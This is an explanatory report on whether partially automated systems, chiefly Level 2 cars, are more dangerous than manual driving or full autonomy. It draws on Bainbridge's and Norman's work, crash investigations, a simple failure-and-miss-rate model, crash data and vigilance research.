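# Whether intermediate autonomy is more dangerous than full autonomy or none

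## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

In intermediate autonomy, a machine does a task by itself while a person stands by to catch its failures or take over. Examples include airliners on autopilot, cars that steer themselves while the driver supervises, and, more recently, software agents that run commands while a user watches. Since the early 1980s, psychologists and engineers have argued that this arrangement is more dangerous than either having a person do the job by hand or using full autonomy, in which the machine deals with its own failures, at least within stated limits, and nobody has to step in for safety.

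A crash in Texas illustrates the concern. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling along Interstate 10 in San Antonio with BlueCruise switched on, a Ford system that steers, controls speed and lets the driver take both hands off the wheel. A Honda was stopped in the same lane. The car ahead of the Ford swerved clear, but the Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the impact, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The investigators concluded that the infotainment system had distracted the Ford's driver, who had come to rely too much on the automation. A camera in the car was tracking the driver's gaze, but a brief glance at the road was enough to reset its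 alert timer.

The argument depends on the fact that a partially automated car needs no help for most of a motorway drive. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who has made the argument for decades, states it most plainly. In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Norman (2016) wrote that the most dangerous stage in the move from manual to full automation comes "when the job is mostly complete".

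### Who watches, and who is the backup

Discussions of cars usually use the six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, that the engineering body SAE International defines in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Only two facts about each of levels 0 to 4 are needed here.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who is the backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no automation) | The driver | Nobody: the driver is driving |
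| 1 (help with steering or speed) | The driver | The driver |
| 2 (steering and speed together) | The driver, constantly | The driver, with or without a warning |
| 3 | The system | The driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | The system, within its limits | The system |

This report calls Level 2 partial automation, and BlueCruise is an example. A Level 2 driver formally has the same duty to watch the road as a driver at Level 0, but the system steers and controls speed, so watching is nearly all the driver has left to do.

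"Intermediate" therefore covers two different jobs. At Level 2, the person must supervise constantly and notice trouble unprompted. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must drive "when the feature requests", as PAVE's public education handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts it. This request is formally called a transition demand. An older chart, SAE International's *Automated Driving*, draws its main dividing line between these two levels, where monitoring passes from the human to the system. Because of this difference, an experiment on how long people can stay alert is much more informative about Level 2 than about Level 3, where the worry is whether someone who was allowed to be reading can take the wheel in time.

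The levels describe what a designer expects of the driver, not what drivers do. SAE says that a driver who neglects to monitor the road "still has the role of driver", so by that standard the driver of the San Antonio Ford was supervising it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic form of the argument comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London. Her five-page paper, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks.

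She begins with the designer, who may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and want to be rid of him. The designer automates whatever he knows how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator, whose job becomes "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody planned as a job. Broadly, the operator now has to monitor the automation and take over when it isn't working.

Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the process swing around its target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a novice. Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average.

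Supervisors also need to know how the plant works. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

Operators also need a picture of what the plant is doing. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build one. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

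Bainbridge thought it would be no easier for the operator just to watch the system and call for help. Citing wartime and post-war research on vigilance, she wrote that nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but somebody must notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, the company installed the computer because it decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and Bainbridge concluded that he has "an impossible task".

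Her last irony, the closest to the present question, is that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training their operators, even though they hardly ever need a person to intervene.

Later writers on cars have drawn heavily on this work. The opinion article *Unsafe At Any Level*, in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the term "leftover allocation" for the practice Bainbridge described and treats Level 2 as a classic example. Its analogy is a team of two in which only your teammate has the instructions. You know only that he may stop without notice, that you must then finish the work at once, and that any failure will be entirely your fault.

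Bainbridge claimed less than later writers sometimes attribute to her. She offered no accident rates and did not say that automated plants were more dangerous than manual ones. The experiments she cites had mixed results. In one, an operator with a computer aid did worse because he still made the decisions himself and also had to check the computer. In another, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Her remedies depend on the process. If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should stop itself. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. A car on a motorway doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because its failures can unfold within seconds and stopping in a live lane is itself dangerous.

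### Norman's objection, and the move to cars

Norman accepted most of Bainbridge's diagnosis but disputed the usual conclusion that industry had automated too much. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, which the Royal Society published in 1990, Norman (1989) blamed poor feedback instead.

One of Norman's cases is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot kept the aircraft straight by correcting more and more, with little sign to the crew, until it reached its limit. The crew then had no time to find the cause, and the 747 rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Norman asks the reader to imagine the same flight with the first officer flying by hand. For the captain, the flying would be just as "automated", but the first officer would probably have remarked that he had to keep correcting more and wondered aloud why.

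Norman also describes a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft hit the ground on approach to Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated. The first officer made his callouts and got no reply, but this captain rarely replied to anyone, so the first officer did not take the silence as a sign of trouble. Norman concludes that people lose track of what a system is doing because nothing and nobody keeps them informed.

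The claim about intermediate autonomy nonetheless comes from his wording. He wrote that automation had reached an "intermediate level of intelligence". It could take over the work, but it could not handle every abnormality or report on itself as a colleague would. He thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent.

Norman's argument conflicts with Bainbridge's, though the two are usually cited together as if they agreed. If inadequate feedback is the whole problem, a machine with intermediate autonomy could be safe as long as it kept its supervisor properly informed. But better displays would not restore the manual skills whose decay worried Bainbridge. Norman conceded that nobody yet knew how to build such feedback in general. A competent programmer could write a warning for one known anomaly, but the next anomaly would be different. Making information available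 also does little good if nobody notices it. In another of Norman's cases, a fuel leak unbalanced an airliner, and the control wheel turned slowly in plain view as the autopilot compensated. Nobody remarked on it until the flight engineer had questioned a fuel gauge reading. When Norman and colleagues informally replayed the incident in a simulator, the engineer missed the wheel again, although he had read the report.

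Casner, Hutchins and Norman (2016) applied the argument to driving. In Norman's summary of their case, the problem is how little time drivers have to respond. A car at 60 mph covers about 90 feet a second, and he estimates that a driver needs ten seconds or more to notice and understand an anomaly. In ten seconds the car travels 900 feet, or nearly 1,100 at the speed of the San Antonio Ford. Airline pilots can take minutes to understand a fault, but they have thorough training and, at cruising height, five or six miles of air beneath them, while drivers have neither. Drivers also have little reason to expect trouble, since the United States had roughly one road death per 100 million vehicle miles in 2014. In another essay, Norman says that supervisors become complacent over hundreds or thousands of hours of the automation working properly.

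Norman's paper also shows how much this literature relies on anecdote. It described the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 at an air show as a fight for control between crew and automation. John Lauber, a former member of the US accident board, pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown too low and too slowly to clear the trees. Norman published a correction, apologised, and said that the conclusions stood without the example. They probably do, but an accident can illustrate a mechanism without showing how often it operates.

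### Four routes to harm

The supervisor's attention may lapse, as it did in San Antonio. An attentive supervisor may misread the machine's state, as the officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did in 1995. The ship ran aground about 17 miles from where they thought it was, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The takeover, when control passes from machine to person, may come too late or take the wrong form. Years of watching may also have worn away the skill that a takeover requires.

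### Three claims under one name

People who say that intermediate autonomy is more dangerous than full autonomy or none may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

People who make this claim may mean that intermediate autonomy is worse than no automation. Showing this for cars would require crash rates for similar drivers in similar vehicles on similar roads, with partial automation on and with it off. Raw crash totals would be misleading because people switch these systems on mostly where driving is already easy. Showing that supervising drivers look away more would not be enough either, because they may still crash less if the automation prevents more collisions than their inattention causes. Norman wrote in his own paper that accident rates in aviation had fallen as automation spread, and that people usually credited the automation. That is only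 a correlation, but it is some evidence against the idea that pilots would have been safer without automation.

The claim may mean that intermediate autonomy is more dangerous than full autonomy. One could test this by comparing Level 2 cars with Level 4 cars on matched roads, but these are different machines. A Level 4 car has to cope with its own failures, and if it crashes less, the reason may be better engineering and a carefully chosen territory, and have little to do with the absence of a drowsy supervisor. Intermediate autonomy could also be more dangerous than full autonomy but safer than manual driving, in which case safety would improve at each step. Danger peaks in the middle only if intermediate autonomy is worse than both.

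Or they may mean that removing the person from the same system would make it safer. This is by far the boldest reading, and the San Antonio crash does not support it. Without a driver, the Ford would still have hit the Honda, because its software did not brake either. On other nights, it would also have hit whatever the driver would have steered around. If the machine stays the same, even a supervisor who catches only one failure in ten makes it safer, unless the supervisor's interventions do more harm than the failures they prevent. Evidence for this reading would therefore have to come from a record of which interventions averted harm and which caused it, or from trials of identical software with and without a supervisor. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which builds on Bainbridge, gives a reason to expect the record to favour the person. It argues that human variability, which engineers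 tend to treat as a liability, is an asset, and that few of their safety measures would work without it.

Neither Bainbridge nor Norman argued for removing the operator without also changing the machine. Norman thought the operator would become unnecessary only if the equipment never failed and could handle every situation.

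## How can a more reliable machine make the whole less safe?

A machine that fails less often can still lead to more crashes if the person watching it gets worse faster than the machine gets better. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, modeled this for companies that test self-driving cars. They treat the car as one system with its safety driver, the employee who sits at the wheel ready to take over when the software goes wrong. A company that calls its testing safe must then show that the driver is alert enough to respond in time and responds correctly, and that the software fails in a pattern a human supervisor can cope with.

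Koopman and Osyk sort software into five regions by how often it fails. At the bottom, the car starts to leave the road every few seconds, and nobody should be testing the software in public. Software that fails moderately often keeps its driver attentive, because another failure is likely within seconds or minutes. The main risks there are a badly planned response and, eventually, fatigue. Once failures become infrequent, the driver loses focus while the software is still failing often enough to be dangerous. Koopman and Osyk call this the "valley of degraded supervision". With further improvement, failures become so rare that the car and driver together are acceptably safe even if the driver is fairly disengaged, especially if the car detects most of its own failures and gives early warning. Level 3 cars are meant to work roughly like this. At the top, the software is believed to essentially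 never fail, and the driver is there in case that belief is wrong.

Koopman and Osyk illustrate this with two curves, one for better supervision and one for worse, but both are hypothetical and not based on measurements of real safety drivers. Only the curve for worse supervision dips far enough to make the test car more dangerous than an ordinary car. They advise companies to tighten supervision as software moves from immature to moderately mature, which is just when companies will be tempted to relax it.

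### The arithmetic

Let f be the failure rate, meaning how often per million miles the machine errs in a way that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. Let m be the miss rate, the share of those failures that the driver doesn't catch in time. The rate of uncaught failures, H, is then

H = f × m(f)

where m(f) indicates that the miss rate depends on how often the machine fails.

Suppose an update cuts f to a tenth of its previous value. H halves if the driver now misses five times the share of failures they missed before, and doubles if they miss twenty times the share. In general, cutting f raises H only where a 1% cut in f raises the miss rate m by more than 1%. An experiment that shows only that people watch a reliable machine less carefully therefore does not establish a valley.

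The numbers in this table are invented, but the assumed rate for manual driving, 2 crashes per million miles, is close to the real American figure. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), a research note from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives about 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3,294 billion miles, or 1.9 per million miles.

| Failures per million miles (f) | Miss rate (m) | Uncaught failures per million miles (H) | Miss rate that would match manual driving |
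|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 2% |
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.6 | Any |

Between the top two rows, the machine becomes ten times as reliable, but the share of failures the driver misses rises fiftyfold, so H rises from 1 to 5. The next tenfold improvement raises the miss rate only sixfold, so H falls to 3, which is still worse than driving by hand. In the last row, the driver misses most failures, but this hardly matters because the machine fails so rarely.

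For someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, about the American average, the machine in the top row fails once a month. At 100 failures per million miles it fails every ten months, and at 10 it fails every eight years. A driver could plausibly stop expecting a failure at some point as the rate falls.

The hump also depends on the top row, where the driver catches 999 of every 1,000 failures. If that driver missed 1% instead, H would start at 10 and then fall to 5, 3 and 0.6. Every improvement in the machine would make the whole safer, although the car would remain worse than manual driving until the last row. A valley therefore occurs only if people supervise a bad machine extremely well and a good one poorly.

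Boredom is only one reason for m to rise. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied how organisations pay people to check AI output. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* reports their finding that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as the system becomes more reliable, because nearly all the effort goes into output that was already correct. Private motorists are not paid to watch the road, but they face a similar trade-off because looking away has no consequences on almost every trip. Experiments are needed to measure how steeply m rises.

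### Two limits, and what breaks them

A miss rate cannot exceed 100%, so H cannot exceed f. By this formula, a supervised machine cannot be more dangerous than the same machine with nobody watching.

It also follows that supervised driving can have a higher crash rate than manual driving only if f, the rate for the machine alone, is higher too. In the invented example, supervised driving is therefore no more dangerous than manual driving once f has fallen to 2, even if the driver is asleep.

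Both limits assume that the supervisor does no harm. Koopman and Osyk were careful here, describing total failures as "including the product" of the two rates, which leaves room for other sources of failure. The fuller formula is

H = f × m + a

where a is the harm that supervision itself creates. A driver may override the machine when it was about to do the right thing. A driver may also suffer mode confusion, which means believing that the automation is in a different state from the one it is in, and switch it off without realising that nobody is now steering.

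A crash in Mountain View, California, in October 2018 appears to be a case of a wrong intervention. A test car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was going about 21 mph in the middle of three lanes when a car on its left began to move over to avoid a box truck. According to Waymo's collision report (2018), the test driver took manual control "out of an abundance of caution" and began moving into the right-hand lane. A motorcycle had just entered that lane to overtake at about 28 mph, and the two collided. The motorcyclist reported injuries. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) says that the software had been tracking the motorcycle and that, in simulation, it slowed down, shifted slightly within its lane and avoided the collision. This is Waymo's account of its own product, but the mechanism is plausible because the driver was attending to the car on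 the left, while the sensors covered every direction.

With the extra term, a supervised machine is more dangerous than the same machine alone when the supervisor causes more crashes than they prevent, that is, when a is greater than f × (1 − m). In the table, the driver of the machine with 100 failures per million miles prevents 95 crashes, so causing half a crash per million miles would matter little. The driver of the machine with one failure per million miles prevents only 0.4, so causing the same half a crash would make that driver a net danger. The case for removing the supervisor therefore gets stronger as the machine improves, unless a also falls. It might, since a driver who rarely intervenes has fewer chances to intervene wrongly.

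The limit relative to manual driving fails in the same way. In this example, a machine that fails once per million miles is twice as safe as a human driver, but when *a* is 1.5, the supervised car would have 2.1 crashes per million miles.

### More miles, and different ones

H is a rate per mile, and automation can change how many miles people drive. *A Quantitative Investigation into the Impact of Partially Automated Vehicles*, from the University of California, Davis, matched owners of Teslas with Autopilot, a partial automation system, to similar owners without it. It attributed an average of 4,884 extra miles a year to the system. Someone who would otherwise drive 12,000 miles a year would drive 41% more, so their crash rate per mile would have to fall by 29% to keep their yearly number of crashes the same. Matching cannot rule out that people who already planned to drive a lot were more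 likely to buy Autopilot.

Automation can also change where people drive. In *Partially Automated Vehicles Are Increasing Vehicle Miles Traveled* (2021), Hardman, Chakraborty and Kohn reported that 36% of surveyed Autopilot users and 21% of users of other systems said they travelled long distances more because of the automation. Long trips are mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile. An owner could therefore have fewer crashes per mile but more crashes in total, even if the automation made no given mile safer or more dangerous.

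### What the three claims require

Intermediate autonomy is more dangerous than no automation only if f × m + a exceeds the manual crash rate. Unless a is substantial, that can happen only if the machine drives worse than people do.

Intermediate autonomy can be more dangerous than full autonomy even where m and a are small, because the comparison is between f × m + a and the failure rate of a different machine. The claim that removing the person from the same machine would help depends entirely on a, and no amount of inattention can support it.

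Koopman and Osyk's valley does not settle any of these. Koopman and Osyk compare more and less reliable machines that all have a supervisor, whereas the popular claim compares supervised machines with manual driving and with full autonomy. H could rise and then fall as the machine improves, yet stay below the manual rate throughout.

### Looking for the hump in real data

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared all three arrangements in San Francisco, excluding freeways. Cruise was then General Motors' self-driving company.

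| Who was driving | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 139.0 | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Test cars with safety drivers, several companies | 9.2 | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo without a driver | 1.0 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise without a driver, unpaid rides | 0.5 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise without a driver, paid rides | 0.3 | 17 | 63.9 |

In these figures, crash rates don't peak at intermediate autonomy. The supervised cars crashed about as often as the Uber drivers, and cars with nobody at the wheel had the highest rates. But the figures can't rule out a peak. Waymo's rate is based on only 14 crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 24. Driverless companies had to report every contact, even a slight one, while Uber drivers may not have reported all of theirs. Cruise published two other estimates for human ride-hail drivers in the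 city, 36.2 and 50.5, and the supervised cars look much safer against those. Chen and Shladover concluded that the samples were too small to decide whether automated cars were safer than human drivers.

The crash rate of a supervised car measures H, but not f or m. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reported 15 crashes per million test miles for Waymo and 67 for Cruise between 2015 and 2019, and warned that these rates do not reflect the systems' own safety because human operators were intervening. Counting takeovers does not reveal f either, since some happen when the car detects a fault and others when the driver is uneasy. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) states that the takeover rate "is not a safety indicator".

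Simulation is one way to separate the two. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) examined every takeover by Waymo's safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019 and simulated what the software would have done over the next few seconds if the driver hadn't intervened. Where the simulated car crossed another road user's path, they also modelled how that person would have reacted. According to the simulations, 27 takeovers prevented a contact and the rest, more than 99.9%, did not. Over the same 6.1 million miles, the supervised cars were involved in 19 actual contacts.

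Taken at face value, this puts f at 46 contacts in 6.1 million miles, or about 7.5 per million, and m at 41%. But in at least 13 of the 19 actual contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, often while it was stopped, which a supervisor could have done little about. Without those, m is 18% at most. The results also bear on a, because two of the actual contacts came after a takeover, and in both the simulation indicated that the collision would have been somewhat worse if the driver had not acted. Waymo built the models and ran the simulations itself, and its trained operators are weak evidence of how private motorists would perform. The study is still valuable because it shows that researchers can estimate f, m and a from ordinary driving records.

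But it gives only one point on the curve. To find a hump, researchers would need f, m and a for the same kind of supervisor at several levels of machine reliability, with H rising and then falling across those levels. To show that the peak is worse than manual driving, they would also need the matched manual crash rates described earlier and the total miles each group drives. Published figures rarely come close to providing all this. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that recent industry disclosures mostly compare supervised systems with the average driver. In one such comparison, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) appeared about seven times safer, but the average driver's car is often older and may have no safety technology.

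Even a well-matched study would need about 40 million miles of driving in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 3 crashes per million miles from 2, at the usual 5% significance threshold. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* therefore recommends recording near misses, harsh braking and late manoeuvres as well as collisions. It also recommends reporting results separately for groups whose ability to supervise differs, such as older and younger drivers.

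## Why do people stop watching a machine that usually works?

During the Second World War, British aircrew flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had obvious reasons to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his experiments in 1948.

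Participants in Mackworth's Clock Test did little more than watch a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step each second, and report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives the rate as about 12 double jumps per half-hour, or one movement in 150. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* gives it as 12 in 20 minutes. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them.

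Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, at least half of the loss came within the first fifteen minutes.

A 10% loss is modest for such a famous result, and participants recovered fully after the half-hour's rest. In another version, the experimenter telephoned after an hour to encourage the participant to try harder, and detection rose sharply, so participants who had been missing jumps could evidently still see them. Telling participants beforehand to expect more signals at a certain time made no difference.

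### Not seeing, not reporting and not looking

A detection rate mixes two quantities, which signal detection theory separates. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the watcher can tell a signal from the background. The response criterion is how much evidence the watcher wants before reporting one. A watcher who becomes more cautious misses more signals but also raises fewer false alarms. Sensitivity is calculated from both rates:

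d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve.

Suppose a watcher reports 84% of signals and wrongly reports 2.3% of non-signals. The z values are 1 and −2, so d′, their difference, is 3. An hour later the hit rate is 69% (z = 0.5). If the false alarm rate has also fallen, to 0.6% (z = −2.5), d′ is still 3 and the watcher is only more cautious. If it is still 2.3%, d′ has dropped to 2.5 and the watcher is worse at telling signals from non-signals. Over 100 non-signals, these two cases differ by fewer than two false alarms.

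Researchers have argued since the early 1960s about whether people who watch for signals report fewer of them over time because they become less sensitive or more cautious. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman had people listen for signals over 45 minutes, with either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Hits and false alarms fell in every condition, a sign that listeners were growing more cautious. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell signals from other sounds, fell only when the sounds came quickly and the signal was a slightly louder tone, so that they had to remember the usual loudness. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in most of them.

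Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that many of these losses of sensitivity could be artefacts. If watchers already make almost no false alarms, their false alarm rate has almost no room to fall, and growing caution looks like lost sensitivity. They asked people to watch for words naming four-legged animals, and for some participants they added the names of other creatures as decoys to draw out more false alarms. When they compared only targets and decoys, sensitivity held steady and caution still grew. Klein and Feltmate think it goes too far to rule out sensitivity loss in every case, but they accept that the usual measures can show a loss where there is none.

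A watcher may also stop paying attention for a moment, which is a separate problem from low sensitivity or too much caution. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes one analysis that found growing caution, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention. Later studies using the same approach confirmed only the increases in caution and lapses.

This matters for cars because the things a supervising driver must notice are rarely faint. By 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded that people do not get worse over time at detecting signals that stay in view. A stopped car stays in view, so lost sensitivity is a poor explanation for missing one. Caution could explain a driver who sees the car drift and waits to see whether it will correct itself. A lapse fits the case of the distracted driver in San Antonio.

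### Rare targets

People also miss things more often when those things are rare, even if they have only just started looking. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, searchers doing an artificial baggage-screening task missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Habit may explain part of this prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who nearly always answer "absent" can start giving that answer too quickly.

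Professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments in which drivers were more likely to miss road hazards when hazards were rare. Approving an AI agent's commands one by one is much like screening baggage.

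The 2005 figures fit directly into the formula for uncaught failures, H = f × m. In 1,000 images, searchers with common targets would miss 35 out of 500, and searchers with rare targets would miss 3 out of 10. The miss rate rises about fourfold, but there are fifty times fewer targets, so total misses fall by more than 90%. Averaged over that range, a 1% cut in f raises m by only about 0.4%, far less than the 1% at which H would start to rise. The curve for drivers could be steeper, since driving differs from searching still images. But the prevalence effect, at the size Wolfe's group measured, does not support the idea that a more reliable machine makes the whole system less safe.

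### Learning to trust the machine

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Their participants monitored an automated system for failures while doing other tasks by hand. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures.

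When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or varied. Trust in the machine impaired their monitoring only when something else needed attention. A Level 2 driver who only watches the road is closer to the group that did well, at least over a short session, but using a phone or touchscreen adds a second task. The experiment suggests that people stop checking a machine more easily when its performance never varies. It compared constant with varying reliability, so it does not measure how fast the miss rate rises as a machine improves.

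People also differ in how well they monitor automation. *Lessons Lost*, a 2021 review from the research organisation MITRE, describes an experiment in which 40 undergraduates monitored an automated system while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. Each did two 40-minute sessions on consecutive days. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency did worse at monitoring. They also tended to be more prone to boredom, with a correlation of about 0.6 between the two scales. Two owners of the same car may therefore miss its failures at quite different rates.

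### Forty minutes in an automated car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, ran the vigilance experiment in a driving simulator. Participants watched for road hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. They detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. By the end they detected 30% fewer than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018).

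That percentage is relative. If drivers caught 90% of hazards at the start, they would catch 63% at the end, and their miss rate would rise from 10% to 37% while the car stayed just as reliable. Using a single value of m for each machine is therefore a simplification, because m also depends on how long the driver has been watching. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that a follow-up by Greenlee and DeLucia reached a similar conclusion.

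The 2018 participants all supervised automation, so their results do not show how much attention they would have lost while driving by hand, which is also monotonous on long drives. The *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports that, in a comparison using four production cars, attention declined more with Level 2 automation than without it.

### Exhausted, bored or busy elsewhere

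Psychologists disagree about why attention lapses, and their explanations imply different remedies. One group holds that watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource. If so, supervisors need rest, shorter watches and signals that are easier to spot, and extra tasks should make them perform worse. The half-hour break that restored Mackworth's participants is consistent with this view. Grier et al. (2003) found that two vigilance tasks produced equally high levels of workload and stress, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that watchers are making little effort. Greenlee's drivers also rated their supervision as demanding and distressing.

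But a telephone call raised detection without giving anyone a rest. Hemmerich and colleagues also note that rewards improve performance in the middle of a watch, though only briefly. If people had used up their capacity to pay attention, they should not be able to improve without rest.

According to the underload account, people stop watching because they have too little to do. Monotony bores them, and their minds wander. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, apply this to partially automated driving on motorways, which demands very little of the driver. The remedy would be to give the driver more to do. In some experiments, people perform worse on an undemanding task than when they have two tasks at once, and they report more mind-wandering as time passes. But Parasuraman and colleagues found the opposite pattern for automation failures, as their participants did well when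 monitoring was their only task. Under a compromise theory, both too much and too little demand are harmful. One experiment found no decline in performance over time at an intermediate level of demand, but this result has not always replicated.

According to a third family of theories, people still have the resources but use them for something else. In the opportunity-cost model, people weigh, often unconsciously, what they gain by continuing against what else they could be doing. In a related theory, mind-wandering is the mind's default state, and people's control over their attention weakens as they adjust to how rarely a signal comes. If these theories are right, rest is unnecessary, and rewards, feedback or more frequent signals should help.

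Klein and Feltmate describe some evidence from 30 published studies that participants start by expecting too many signals, then reduce their reports towards the number that really occur. This explains their growing caution without assuming fatigue. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward reduced the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, although rarity still influenced people more than reward did. In Mackworth's experiments, feedback also reduced or removed the decline in detection over time.

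Practical attempts to change the incentive to watch have been less encouraging. Wolfe's group tried seven ways to improve the search for rare targets, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. A baggage scanner can show its operator a fictitious knife, but a car manufacturer cannot reasonably stage swerves towards a barrier to keep drivers alert.

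Klein and Feltmate expect no single explanation to prevail, and different ones may well apply at different moments of the same trip. A driver two hours into a night journey may be tired. The same driver may pick up a phone five minutes into the morning commute, long before any resource could run out, because the car has handled that road every day for a year.

### When looking away is sensible

If failures are rare and checking takes effort, checking less can be a sound decision. Let p be the chance that a check catches a harmful failure, L the harm it would prevent, and c the effort of the check, in the same units as L. Checking is worthwhile only if p × L is greater than c. As the machine improves, p falls but c does not, so a check is less likely to be worthwhile.

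If a machine fails 10 times per million miles, a driver going 60 mph would have to watch for about 1,670 hours to meet one failure. If the driver would pay $10 an hour to be free to do something else, watching costs about $16,700 per failure. That is worth paying to prevent a serious injury, but not a dented bumper. For a machine that fails once per million miles, the cost would be about $167,000.

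*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* modelled a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated, and found that the best strategy was to check the automation equally often however reliable it was. This makes some sense, because how often a person needs to look depends on how fast a fault turns into harm, and a more reliable machine's faults don't necessarily develop more slowly. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently.

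Occasional checks do little to protect a driver on a motorway, though they are a reasonable way to supervise a slow chemical process. Suppose a failure becomes a crash after five seconds. A driver who glances up once every 50 seconds will see only about one failure in ten before the crash, and even then will often have no time left to react. Drivers more or less have to choose between watching nearly all the time and accepting that they are not a backup.

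The driver's private calculation also leaves out other people, such as the person in the other car who died in San Antonio. And drivers don't know p, so they infer it from experience, which is much weaker evidence than it feels. Someone who has driven 12,000 miles without a failure, about a year's driving, can rule out with 95% confidence only failure rates above about 250 per million miles. That is more than a hundred times the manual crash rate of roughly 2 per million. A year without incident will persuade most people that a car can drive itself, even though it could still crash far more often than a human driver if nobody were supervising it.

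Not every complacent person seems to put the effort saved on monitoring to good use. In the MITRE review, students who scored high on complacency were worse both at monitoring and at the tracking they did by hand. If they had been shifting effort from a reliable machine to a task that needed it more, their tracking should have benefited.

### Is this only a laboratory effect?

Peter Hancock, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida, argues in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) that researchers partly created the vigilance decrement, the decline in how well people detect signals over time. He proposes that the decline reflects being forced to monitor a display, and that it is misleading to treat it as a loss of capacity. Laboratory participants do not choose what they watch, and missing a signal has no consequences for anyone.

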